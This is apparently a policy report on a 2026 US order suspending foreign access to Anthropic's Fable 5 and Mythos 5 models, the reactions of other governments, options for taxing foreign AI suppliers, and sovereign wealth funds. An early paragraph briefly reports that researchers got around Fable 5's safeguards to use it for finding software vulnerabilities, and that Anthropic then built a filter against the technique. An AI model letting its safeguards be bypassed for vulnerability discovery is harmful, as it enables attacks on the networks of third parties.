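According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off Americans as well because, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59, less than five hours after the order, when it was already 13 June in Europe.

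The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which let them use the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but disagreed. It tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

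The order's legal basis was a set of export rules about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no precedent for using these rules to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export, since the user receives the model's answers and not the model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A foreign government that objected had to rely on an American court to overturn it.

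The US government lifted the order in stages, starting with Americans. The letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls completely, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said then that it was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its domestic and international partners.

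The direct economic damage was probably small, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. The loss was more serious for organisations that protect computer networks. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) confirms that the ban applied to foreign cyber defenders. The ban did not restrict attackers who used other models.

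### How governments responded

Many politicians concluded that their countries needed their own AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a dependent nation "can be unplugged overnight" (Rennolds, *'Wake-up call': Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access*, 2026). France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, called for more investment. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the official French AI and Digital Council, described the order as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. In India, the debate led to a proposal for a public fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

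Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was more restrained. He told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they didn't diversify afterwards (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

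A British minister told the House of Lords that the country's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, and that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This testing gave Britain information about the models but no right to keep using them. The Next Web reported that Britain also asked for an exemption and was refused, though this account is disputed.

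At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to a source cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The controls ended within two weeks, but the publicly stated reasons were the new safeguards and the American risk evaluation, so it's unclear whether allied pressure made any difference.

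Anthropic, by contrast, promised the US government earlier access to new models for its testers, computing power for their work, and advance copies of the company's reports on misuse. The US government came out of the dispute with a closer relationship to the supplier, while most foreign users only regained access.

### Raising the price and cutting the supply

A company that raises its price still wants to keep the customer, so the risk of losing the sale limits how much it can charge. Any rival with a good enough model lowers that limit further.

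A government that cuts off access has different aims from the supplier and bears a different cost. Suppose the accounting firm pays the capped fee of 31 and the supplier's cost is 5. A cut-off then costs the supplier 26 a year in profit. At the American federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the US Treasury loses at most about 5.5 a year in tax revenue. If the firm has no other AI, it has to pay people again, which costs it 19 more a year at the start and 47.9 more by the third renewal. The rival's price has kept the fee steady throughout but has not reduced the harm from losing every supplier at once.

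Rival suppliers offer little protection against withdrawal because the same government can restrict them too. While Anthropic's models were under export controls, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Contracts protect a buyer better against price rises than against being cut off. A buyer can negotiate a fixed fee for ten years, a long notice period and help with moving its data elsewhere. But no American supplier can promise to disobey a US government order to cut off service, so protection against such an order has to come from the US government. Geist (2026) therefore wants Canada to seek legal assurances that Washington will judge Canadian firms by the same security requirements as American ones.

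The stated purpose of the June order was security, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, so it doesn't show that the United States used AI to extract concessions from other countries. But Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which America uses AI as a weapon against its allies. Either way, the episode showed that a cut-off is technically easy and that close allies are not exempt.

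Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, the order also deprived American firms of the models, which must have added to the pressure to lift it. If suppliers learn to verify nationality, a future government could cut off foreign users with much less harm to its own economy.

### What user countries can offer or withhold

A country can threaten to close its market to a foreign AI company. Foreign users matter to these companies, and Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, but individual countries matter much less. Malaysia accounts for 0.86 percent of OpenAI's revenue by the web traffic measure that Quach and Huang used. Closing the market would also deprive the country's own firms of a useful tool, so the threat is more credible early on, while they can still manage without it. It is also better suited to bargaining with a company over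 fees than with the company's home government, which would lose little of the revenue itself.

Once an AI company has copied a country's medical records or local-language recordings and trained a model on them, the government can't take back what the model has learned. This makes data better to sell than to threaten to withhold. A country keeps some leverage from data that needs constant updating, such as current hospital or factory records. But if the data is useful mainly for serving that country, withholding it mostly makes the country's own AI services worse.

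**Minerals.** Nobody can move a mineral deposit, but buyers can still stockpile the metal, find other deposits or redesign the product, as Jamaica discovered with bauxite in the twentieth century. Most countries with useful minerals also sell them to foreign refiners and manufacturers, not to AI companies. An export ban would therefore hurt local miners and their foreign customers first, and would affect AI only later, through the supply chain. A country that refines most of the world's supply of a material has more bargaining power than one that only mines it. The G7 countries are worried about their dependence on Chinese supply chains as well as on American AI.

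Electricity is hard to store and costly to send over long distances, so a country with plenty of it can attract data centres. Once a company has built one, the country gains bargaining power, as with earlier fixed investments, because the company can't take the building or the power connection with it. But the company can move the AI work to another data centre with spare capacity. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests using this leverage early, by making guaranteed access to AI a condition of data centre investment.

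The strongest bargaining power comes from hosting chipmaking suppliers that AI companies can't easily replace, but few countries have them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on chips. Japanese firms supply about half the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. Taiwan's TSMC makes at least 80 percent of advanced chips, and three companies, two of them Korean, dominate the supply of memory that AI processors need.

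An American order can stop Dutch or Korean firms from using an AI model by the end of the day, but Dutch or Korean export bans would take longer to do damage. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the machines they have, and AI companies could keep using the chips they have already bought, so the damage would build up over years. A halt in Korean memory exports would take effect sooner, because companies need new memory for every new processor, but existing models would still run.

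The embargo would also hurt the chipmakers that buy from ASML, including Taiwanese and Korean ones, before it hurt any American AI company. South Korea would be giving up one of its most profitable exports to protect access to a service that costs it far less than those exports earn. These bottlenecks are therefore more useful for discouraging a long, deliberate cut-off than for ending a short one. In June, the order applied to Japanese, Korean and Dutch users like everyone else, even though their countries control these bottlenecks.

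### The case for acting together

Middle powers, countries with some economic weight but no leading AI company, could pool their bargaining power. The twelve Asian economies in Quach and Huang's estimate account for about 16 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. An AI company could do without Malaysia's business, but none would willingly lose that of all twelve. If the group also included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, it would have control over chipmaking bottlenecks, and members without such control could contribute customers, electricity or money.

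Countries can also afford better fallbacks as a group. Quach and Huang recommend regional cooperation on computing power, common standards and fallback capability, because each country would otherwise pay for its own. Their goal is dependence that is "productive, diversified, measurable, and reversible". A common standard for connecting software to AI models, for example, would make it cheaper to switch suppliers, which would lower the most a supplier could charge anyone to renew a contract.

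European researchers disagree about what a joint effort should aim for. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with shared investment in models and chips. Röttger thinks Europe can't compete with the leading American models and should secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that Europe needs several suppliers of its own, because it can't count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models. Röttger's approach could bring results sooner, but the US government would still decide whether Europe has access.

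At the G7 summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for international cooperation on structured access to advanced models and a trade framework for chips that excludes China. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. Members would get more reliable access, and the United States would get their help in controlling the supply of chips. That could be a fair exchange, but countries that have committed their chipmaking industries to an American-led framework would find it harder to use them as leverage against the United States. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a more balanced arrangement, a permanent transatlantic forum where governments and regulators could settle disputes about advanced AI before they lead to a cut-off.

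European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the G7 that access was in the "mutual interest" of American and European companies because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected (The National, 2026). This is a good argument on security, because a European bank that can't repair its software is also a risk to the American banks it deals with. The argument is weaker for a country that the United States hardly trades with.

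The history of OPEC and the bauxite producers suggests that a coalition lasts only while its members resist separate deals. The temptation to seek one was visible within weeks of the June order. If Canada can't get equal treatment for its firms, Geist wants it to get access before other allies. That would be a sensible second choice for Canada, but Japan, Britain or Germany could each make an equally good case for going first. The United States could then offer early access to whichever country asked for the least in return.

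## Taxing foreign AI suppliers

A country has to ask for access to American models, but it can tax their suppliers on its own to try to recover some of the money that goes abroad. Ordinary corporate tax rarely does this, because a company that sells over the internet usually needs no office in the customer's country. Governments have therefore looked for other things to tax, such as payments by local firms or sales to local customers. Whether the country ends up richer depends on who bears the tax, which may not be the company named in the law.

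### Who bears a tax on the fee

Suppose the government charges a 10 percent withholding tax on the fee of 30 that the accounting firm pays the supplier. The firm must deduct the tax before it pays. If the supplier leaves its price at 30, it receives 27 and the treasury receives 3. The firm's costs haven't changed, and 3 less leaves the country, so national income is 3 higher than without the tax.

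However, many international contracts contain a gross-up clause, which requires the customer to cover any such tax. To receive 30 after the deduction, the supplier has to charge 33.33. The treasury then collects 3.33, but the country gains nothing, because the local firm pays all of it and 30 still goes abroad. The treasury also loses 0.67 in profit tax, at a rate of 20 percent, because the firm's profit falls by 3.33.

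How much of a tax a supplier can pass on to its customers depends on what limits its price. A supplier that charges 5 and needs all of it to cover its costs must pass on the whole tax or stop selling. One that already charges 48 can raise its price only to 50, because above that its customer would go back to human workers.

| | Fee of 5 | Fee of 30, supplier absorbs the tax | Fee of 30, supplier passes it on | Fee of 48 |
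|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays | 5.56 | 30 | 33.33 | 50 |
| Treasury collects | 0.56 | 3 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Supplier keeps | 5 | 27 | 30 | 45 |
| Country gains | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the fee is 30 before the tax, Levy Yeyati's pricing formula suggests that the supplier would bear most of the tax. The formula gives the supplier five-ninths of the gap between its own cost and the cost of human work. With the tax, the supplier must charge 5.56 to cover its cost of 5. The gap therefore narrows slightly, the fee rises to 30.25, and the country gains about 2.8.

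The result is different if a rival's offer sets the price, because the tax applies to the rival too. In the earlier example, a rival charged 25 and switching would cost the firm 6, so the supplier could charge at most 31. To keep 25 after tax, the rival now has to charge 27.8, so the supplier can raise its fee to almost 34. A tax on foreign AI therefore takes the most from foreign suppliers when they have market power, and falls mostly on the country's own firms when suppliers compete hard.

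Existing digital taxes give some idea of how suppliers respond to being taxed. Google added 2 percent to the bills of advertisers in Britain after the country introduced its tax in 2020. But the advertisers may not bear the full cost of the surcharge, because they bid for much of their space at auction and can respond by bidding less.

### Six kinds of tax

| Tax | What it applies to | Who pays it to the state | Who tends to bear it | Main ways around it |
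|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | Price of the AI service | Supplier for sales to households, customer for business purchases | Households and businesses that can't deduct it | Suppliers that don't register, purchases through another country |
| Digital services tax | Supplier's revenue from local users | Supplier | Depends on market power | Bundling AI with untaxed services |
| Withholding tax | Payments sent abroad | Customer | Depends on market power | Billing through a country with a favourable treaty |
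| Customs duty | Value of what crosses the border electronically | Importer | Mostly users | Moving servers into the country |
| Token tax | Amount of text processed | Supplier | Mostly users of cheap models | Counting tokens differently |
| Shared profit tax | Part of worldwide profit | Supplier | Mostly the supplier's owners | Reporting lower profits |

A consumption tax such as value-added tax (VAT) is the easiest to defend in a trade dispute, since domestic and foreign suppliers pay the same rate. Most businesses deduct the VAT on their AI fees, so the tax raises money mainly from households. Banks and hospitals are exceptions in many countries, because they don't charge VAT on their own services and can't deduct what they pay. A hospital with an AI fee of 30 would owe 6 in VAT at a rate of 20 percent. It owes no VAT on wages, so the tax gives it a small reason to keep its employees.

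**Digital services taxes** apply to the revenue that large companies earn from a country's users, whether or not the companies have an office there or make a profit. Most governments designed these taxes before people paid for AI, and the European Union's latest plan still largely leaves it out. *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European Council President António Costa proposed a 3 percent tax on companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and more than €50 million in digital revenue from the EU. It would cover online advertising, digital marketplaces and sales of user data. An AI company would owe the tax on revenue from advertisements in its chatbot but not on the fees an accounting firm pays it for AI bookkeeping.

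The European Commission expects the tax to raise about €5.9 billion a year. The money would go into the EU's budget, so a member state that had lost wage tax revenue to AI would benefit only indirectly.

Kenya's version is broader. From 2021 the country charged foreign digital companies 1.5 percent of their Kenyan sales, and in December 2024 it replaced this with a "significant economic presence" tax. The new tax is 30 percent of an assumed profit, set at a tenth of the company's Kenyan sales, so it comes to 3 percent of sales. On a fee of 30, Kenya would receive 0.9, leaving most of the supplier's rent untaxed. It would receive 7.5 if it could tax the supplier's actual profit of 25 at the same rate, but its officials would then have to check the supplier's costs. Most of those costs arise abroad, and Persia found such checks difficult with its oil company.

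Taxing foreign AI suppliers would raise modest sums at today's level of spending. A 3 percent tax on what the Philippines pays OpenAI would raise between $10.5 million and $17.5 million a year, based on the earlier estimate of those payments.

A withholding tax works best when the customer is a business, because households that pay by card won't deduct the tax. Tax treaties are the main legal obstacle. Under many of them, a fee for using software counts as business profit, which the customer's country can't tax if the supplier has no office there. Others allow a tax on royalties or technical services, so the outcome can depend on how the payment is described in the contract. The tax also applies to the whole fee, whatever the supplier's costs, so a supplier that spent 28 to earn 30 would lose money after a 10 percent deduction.

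**Customs duties.** A duty on electronic transmissions would tax an AI's answers as imports. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) lists questions a customs office would face, including what the product is, what it is worth, when it was imported and where it came from. None of these is easy to answer for an AI service. A subscriber may send thousands of prompts for one monthly price, and a model trained in California may run on servers in Singapore. If the supplier moves the servers into the customer's country, there may be no import to tax.

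Some developing countries still want the option of charging customs duties. Jose explains that many of them lack strong systems for taxing income and consumption and rely more on customs revenue. They also see duties as a way to protect young domestic companies, which VAT can't do because it applies to those companies too.

**Token taxes.** Politicians and businesspeople in the United States have proposed taxing AI by the token. The investor Mark Cuban suggested charging AI providers a fixed amount per token. This would fall hardest on cheap models, whose competition stops expensive suppliers from charging more. At the prices quoted earlier, a tax of $1 per million output tokens would add 4 percent to the price of Claude Opus 4.6 and 87 percent to that of MiniMax M2.5. If the price of Opus then fell by 90 percent, the same tax would equal 40 percent of its price.

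Suppliers can also redefine the token, because they decide how their software splits text. A tax set as a percentage of what the customer pays avoids both problems. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge of this kind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a levy of about 3 percent on revenue from AI use.

Countries could also agree to divide the right to tax a company's worldwide profit according to where its customers are. Governments negotiated such a scheme, called Amount A, at the OECD. It was meant for companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent. The customers' countries would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

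An AI company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $30 billion would have $20 billion of profit above a 10 percent margin, and its customers' countries could tax a quarter of that, or $5 billion. A country with 2 percent of the company's sales could tax $100 million of the profit and would collect $25 million at a 25 percent rate. A 3 percent tax on the company's $2 billion of sales there would raise $60 million.

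The profit tax raises less here, but the supplier can't easily pass it on, because the price that maximizes profit before the tax also maximizes it afterwards. But a company without profits owes nothing, and the leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026.

### A simulation of taxes on AI rent

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig of University College London compares several of these taxes in a model of a country that imports its AI. Companies use AI alongside office workers and robots alongside manual workers. Over time, AI takes over nearly all office tasks. The AI's foreign owner charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added in office work, or about 13 percent of the country's total output. Local companies pay this markup as a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profits.

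| Policy | Revenue from taxes on companies and automation, % of output | Foreigners' share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the rent, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

Corporate tax raises almost nothing because companies deduct the licence fee and competition drives down the return on their machines. The robot tax applies to those machines and doesn't tax the rent. Only the levy and the withholding tax do, because they apply to the revenue or payment at its source. They also slow the foreign owner's purchases of local companies, which the rent funds. Wossnig believes a token tax would also fail to tax the rent, but he didn't simulate one because his model contains no tokens.

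Most of the AI levy's revenue comes from AI income other than rent, including the ordinary return on computers. A 10 percent levy that raises 3.7 percent of output must apply to income worth 37 percent of output, nearly three times the rent.

Moving servers abroad doesn't reduce the levy's revenue, which is 3.7 percent of output whether all of the AI's computing takes place in the country or only a fifth of it. But the owner can book its income in a low-tax country. When Wossnig allows for this with the full set of taxes in place, revenue falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and foreigners' share of the capital rises from 34 to 48 percent. A country that taxes AI revenue would therefore need strict rules on where companies record their sales.

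In the model, competition also reduces foreign ownership. As rival suppliers and open models push down the markup, the foreign owner's share of the capital falls towards zero, but the government has no rent left to tax. Wossnig treats this as a choice between capturing the rent and eliminating it through competition.

In the accounting firm example, competition can still raise tax revenue. If the fee drops from 30 to 5, the firm's profit rises by 25, and a 20 percent profit tax brings in another 5. A withholding tax would raise only 3, even if the supplier bore all of it. In Wossnig's model, tax revenue doesn't rise this way because competition also reduces local companies' profits, and their customers or workers gain instead.

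The most worrying result comes from a version of the simulation in which the owner supplies less AI when taxes reduce its rent. Output ends up about 22 percent lower than without the taxes. The rent was only 13 percent of output, so on these figures the country would have been better off leaving it untaxed. Wossnig cautions that his model amplifies lasting losses of output, and he limits the loss in each period to keep the total credible. The size of the effect is therefore unreliable, but the result is awkward for a paper whose central recommendation is the levy.

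All of this comes from one author's model. Wossnig assumes the rent, basing it on the markups of powerful American companies in general, not on AI suppliers' accounts. The taxes rank the same when he varies the markup from 10 to 40 percent. The figures for foreign ownership are much less reliable, because the main version of the model has no trade in goods and the owner can spend its rent only on the country's assets. When the owner can take some of the rent home as goods, its share of the capital can be anywhere from zero to 70 percent. The model also leaves out tax treaties and retaliation.

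### Higher costs and slower adoption

Opponents argue that the customer's country ends up paying these taxes through higher AI prices. The head of CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told Stanciuc that European sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying the national digital taxes. The group has an interest in making this claim, but the arithmetic supports it when suppliers pass the tax on to customers.

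The damage is greater if some firms stop buying. Suppose a small business would save 32 by using AI at a fee of 30. If a tax raises the fee to 33.33, the business doesn't buy the AI, loses the net saving of 2, and pays no tax. Studies of customs duties that Jose cites similarly find that, across whole economies, duties on digital imports would raise little money and would increase costs even for traditional businesses that depend on digital tools. Those businesses might then export less and pay less in other taxes.

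Slower adoption isn't always a loss, though. If firms ignore the wider costs of adopting AI, as Athey and Scott Morton argue, a tax could make them take more notice of those costs. But a tax too small to change a firm's decision only raises the price of what the firm sells to displaced workers, unless the government spends the revenue on their behalf.

A tax is easiest to justify when a supplier charges well above its costs and customers would keep buying anyway. AI prices have been falling steeply, which suggests many suppliers don't yet have that much pricing power. Poorer countries have another reason for caution, because only a small group of professionals there has begun to benefit from AI, and higher prices could stop those benefits from spreading.

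### The lapsed ban on digital customs duties

For nearly 28 years, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They first made the promise in 1998 and renewed it every few years. The promise had little legal force, since no country could bring a WTO case against another solely for breaking it.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions expired on 30 March 2026, at the end of a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States wanted to extend it until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only the usual two years. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) blamed the two countries for blocking an agreement among 164 members. Jose describes the dispute more evenly, as a disagreement over what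 the compromise should be. In May, Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension.

Many countries have since renewed the promise among themselves. According to Junio's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), 66 members (67 by Jose's count) with about 70 percent of world trade agreed to begin applying an e-commerce agreement that bans such duties between them. The agreement formally enters into force once 45 of them ratify it. A separate group of 23 members promised not to charge one another these duties from 8 May.

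The e-commerce agreement's status in the WTO is still disputed. The proposal to make it an official WTO agreement is blocked, and Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported in July that the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan were questioning its standing. At a meeting on 5 and 6 October, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to be the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps its documents. The EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The meeting ended without a decision on the lapsed ban, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported.

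It was never clear that the old ban covered AI services. India, South Africa and Indonesia thought countries could tax the content of a transmission as long as they didn't tax the transmission itself. Under another common reading, the ban covered digital versions of goods, such as films and books, but not services. The United States and most other rich countries wanted the ban to cover everything sent over the internet.

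The lapse has changed little in practice so far. Jose doesn't expect many countries to introduce duties soon, because they are so hard to collect. Indonesia came closest while the ban was in force. In 2018 it created a customs category for software and other digital goods, but it set the rate at zero. It has since promised the United States that it will abolish the category.

### American retaliation

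Most of the companies that digital taxes affect are American, and the United States regards the taxes as discrimination against them. On 26 June 2026, President Donald Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals made with the Country", so concessions a country had already made to Washington would not protect it.

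For most countries, the possible loss from American tariffs is far larger than the revenue from a digital tax. A government that raises $60 million a year from the tax might put billions of dollars' worth of exports at risk. Even if American customers paid part of the tariff, many exporters would lose their market.

Trump may find it hard to carry out the threat immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. The law he turned to next, Section 122 of the Trade Act, allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 of the same act has no such limit but requires an investigation first. The US government used it between 2019 and 2021 to investigate digital taxes in France, the United Kingdom and several other countries. It decided on 25 percent tariffs against some of these countries, then suspended the tariffs while negotiations continued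 at the OECD. In July 2026 it returned to Section 301 for a new set of tariffs, according to China Daily's *US to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026).

Under this pressure, Canada repealed its digital services tax, India dropped its levy on foreign digital companies, and Italy agreed to reform its own digital tax. Britain has kept its tax despite a separate threat in April of "a big tariff on the UK". *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), a defence of the tax by the campaign group Tax Justice UK, argues that giving it up would reward companies that already use international structures to pay very little tax.

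Trade agreements can make such concessions hard to reverse. Jose cites an analysis of American deals with nine trading partners, in which the United States sought promises on digital taxes and data by threatening higher tariffs on other goods. Several partners agreed never to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The USTR says that dozens of countries, including nearly all of America's major trading partners, have promised not to put tariffs on its digital exports. A promise about customs duties doesn't rule out a digital services tax or VAT.

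The EU is the largest bloc considering a new digital tax. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said after the first day of a summit in late November that the proposal had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But the leaders left without agreeing on the budget the tax would help fund, Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported. The tax needs the consent of every member state, including those with the most to lose from American tariffs. Still, the EU is better placed than most to resist that pressure, because the United States would be putting tariffs on one of its largest trading partners.

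### Tax talks at the OECD and the United Nations

An international agreement would make retaliation less likely, but the one designed for this purpose, Amount A, never took effect, largely because it needed American ratification. In late October 2026, countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue its work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The request keeps the talks going but gives no country new taxing rights.

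The OECD's other large project, a minimum tax of 15 percent on multinationals' profits, is in force in many countries but does little for a country that only buys AI. The country where the supplier books its profit usually has first claim to the extra tax, as Ireland's receipts show. Governments also agreed in January 2026 to exempt American groups from the main rules that let other countries collect that tax.

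Many developing countries would rather negotiate at the United Nations, where they have more votes. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account by a group that supports the talks, calls the planned convention the biggest change to global tax rules in history. One of the convention's first protocols is to cover income from cross-border services, which would include much of what AI companies sell. The protocol could let a country tax a foreign supplier that has customers there but no office. Negotiators are due to finish in 2027, but the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

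Even a successful protocol might not override the thousands of existing bilateral tax treaties. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reported that at talks in August 2026, some governments supported an obligation to renegotiate treaties that conflict with the convention. That obligation couldn't bind the United States unless it joined. But Kenya and Brazil, for example, have no income tax treaty with the United States, so the threat of tariffs is a bigger obstacle than treaty law to taxing an American supplier that bills their customers from the United States.

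## Holding shares in AI companies and hosting their data centres

The United States threatens countries that tax its AI companies, but it generally lets foreigners buy shares in them. A country that pays AI fees can therefore try to get some of the money back as a shareholder.

Suppose a country's residents account for 2 percent of an AI supplier's sales and own 2 percent of its shares. If the supplier earns the same margin everywhere, their part of its total profit equals the profit it makes on sales to them. The supplier has costs of 5 and a profit of 25 on the accounting firm's fee of 30, so the country's net cost is 5. At a fee of 48, the profit is 43 and the net cost is still 5. American corporate tax of 21 percent comes out of the profit first, which raises the net cost to about 10 at a fee of 30 and 14 at a fee of 48, but the shareholders still recover most of any price increase.

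Stakes in AI companies that match a country's share of AI use are expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, TechNode Global reported. The Philippines accounts for 2.33 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. Buying 2.33 percent of a company worth $965 billion would cost it $22.5 billion, or nearly 5 percent of its GDP, and a stake in one company would not be enough because Filipinos buy AI from several.

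### How large a fund would have to be

A government can also buy a broad mix of foreign assets and use the income to offset the AI bill. The fund it needs is

*assets as a share of GDP = AI fees as a share of GDP ÷ annual return*

If fees reach 3 percent of GDP and the fund earns 4 percent a year after inflation, the country needs assets worth 75 percent of GDP to pay the fees from the fund's returns.

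| AI fees, % of GDP | Fund needed at a 3% return | At 4% | At 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% of GDP | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 167% | 125% | 83% |

A 4 percent return is a reasonable assumption. Norway's oil fund has earned 4.51 percent a year since 1998 after inflation and costs, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). But the 75 percent figure leaves out economic growth. If GDP grows by 2 percent a year and AI fees grow with it, the fund has to reinvest half its return to keep up, and the country needs a fund worth 150 percent of GDP.

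Few countries have that much. Norway's fund held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about four times Norway's GDP. State-owned investors in the United Arab Emirates manage $2.9 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*, or about five times GDP. Singapore also qualifies. Its state investor Temasek alone had assets worth nearly 60 percent of GDP in 2025, and GIC, which manages the country's reserves, is probably larger. But all the world's sovereign wealth funds together hold $15.2 trillion, according to EnterpriseAM, or about 13 percent of world GDP.

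Even rich funds may have little to spare. Transfers from Norway's fund have covered 20 to 25 percent of the government's yearly budget, according to The Star's *Norway’s giant fund sounds a warning on Iran* (2026). Norway would therefore have to cut other spending or draw down the fund to pay a large new bill.

A country that starts from nothing and saves 1 percent of GDP a year at a 4 percent return needs 35 years to build a fund worth 75 percent of GDP, or 47 years if its economy grows by 2 percent a year. Borrowing doesn't help much, because a government that pays 3 percent interest after inflation and earns 4 percent keeps only 1 percent. It would have to borrow three times its GDP to earn as much as that fund. South Korea's new sovereign wealth fund plans to invest 5.7 percent of GDP over five years, Bove reports. At a 4 percent return, that would bring in about 0.2 percent of GDP a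 year. The fund's main purpose is to develop high-tech industries such as AI and chips.

National income statistics would also miss much of the benefit, because they count dividends and interest from abroad but not rising share prices. Norway's fund received about 443 billion kroner in dividends, interest and rent in 2025, or 2 percent of its value, while its total return before currency changes was 2,362 billion. Anthropic shares would bring in no cash for now, because the company plans to pay no dividends (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A government that held them would have to sell some whenever it needed money to pay for AI.

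### Who already owns shares in AI

Many people own AI shares through their pensions without having chosen them. Pension savings exceed a year's GDP in Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Suppose a country has pension savings worth 150 percent of GDP, with half in foreign shares and a third of those in technology companies. Its people own foreign technology shares worth 25 percent of GDP. If those companies earn profits equal to 3 percent of their market value, the savers' part is 0.75 percent of GDP, or a quarter of a fee bill of 3 percent of GDP.

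Germany and France have relatively small pension funds because they pay most pensions out of current contributions, and most people in poorer countries have no pension savings. Pension funds also distribute the gains from AI shares unevenly. A retired accountant may profit from the AI that replaced the younger accountant who succeeded her and who has hardly begun to save. A state fund can spend its income on the younger accountant or use it to replace lost tax on wages.

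Some states own large stakes in AI developers and the companies that supply them. Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026) gives the value of Norway's holdings on 30 June:

| Company | Norway's stake | Value, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.28% | 62 |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | 1.17% | 50 |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | 35 |
| TSMC | 1.7% | 34 |
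| SpaceX, owner of xAI | 0.05% | 1.2 |

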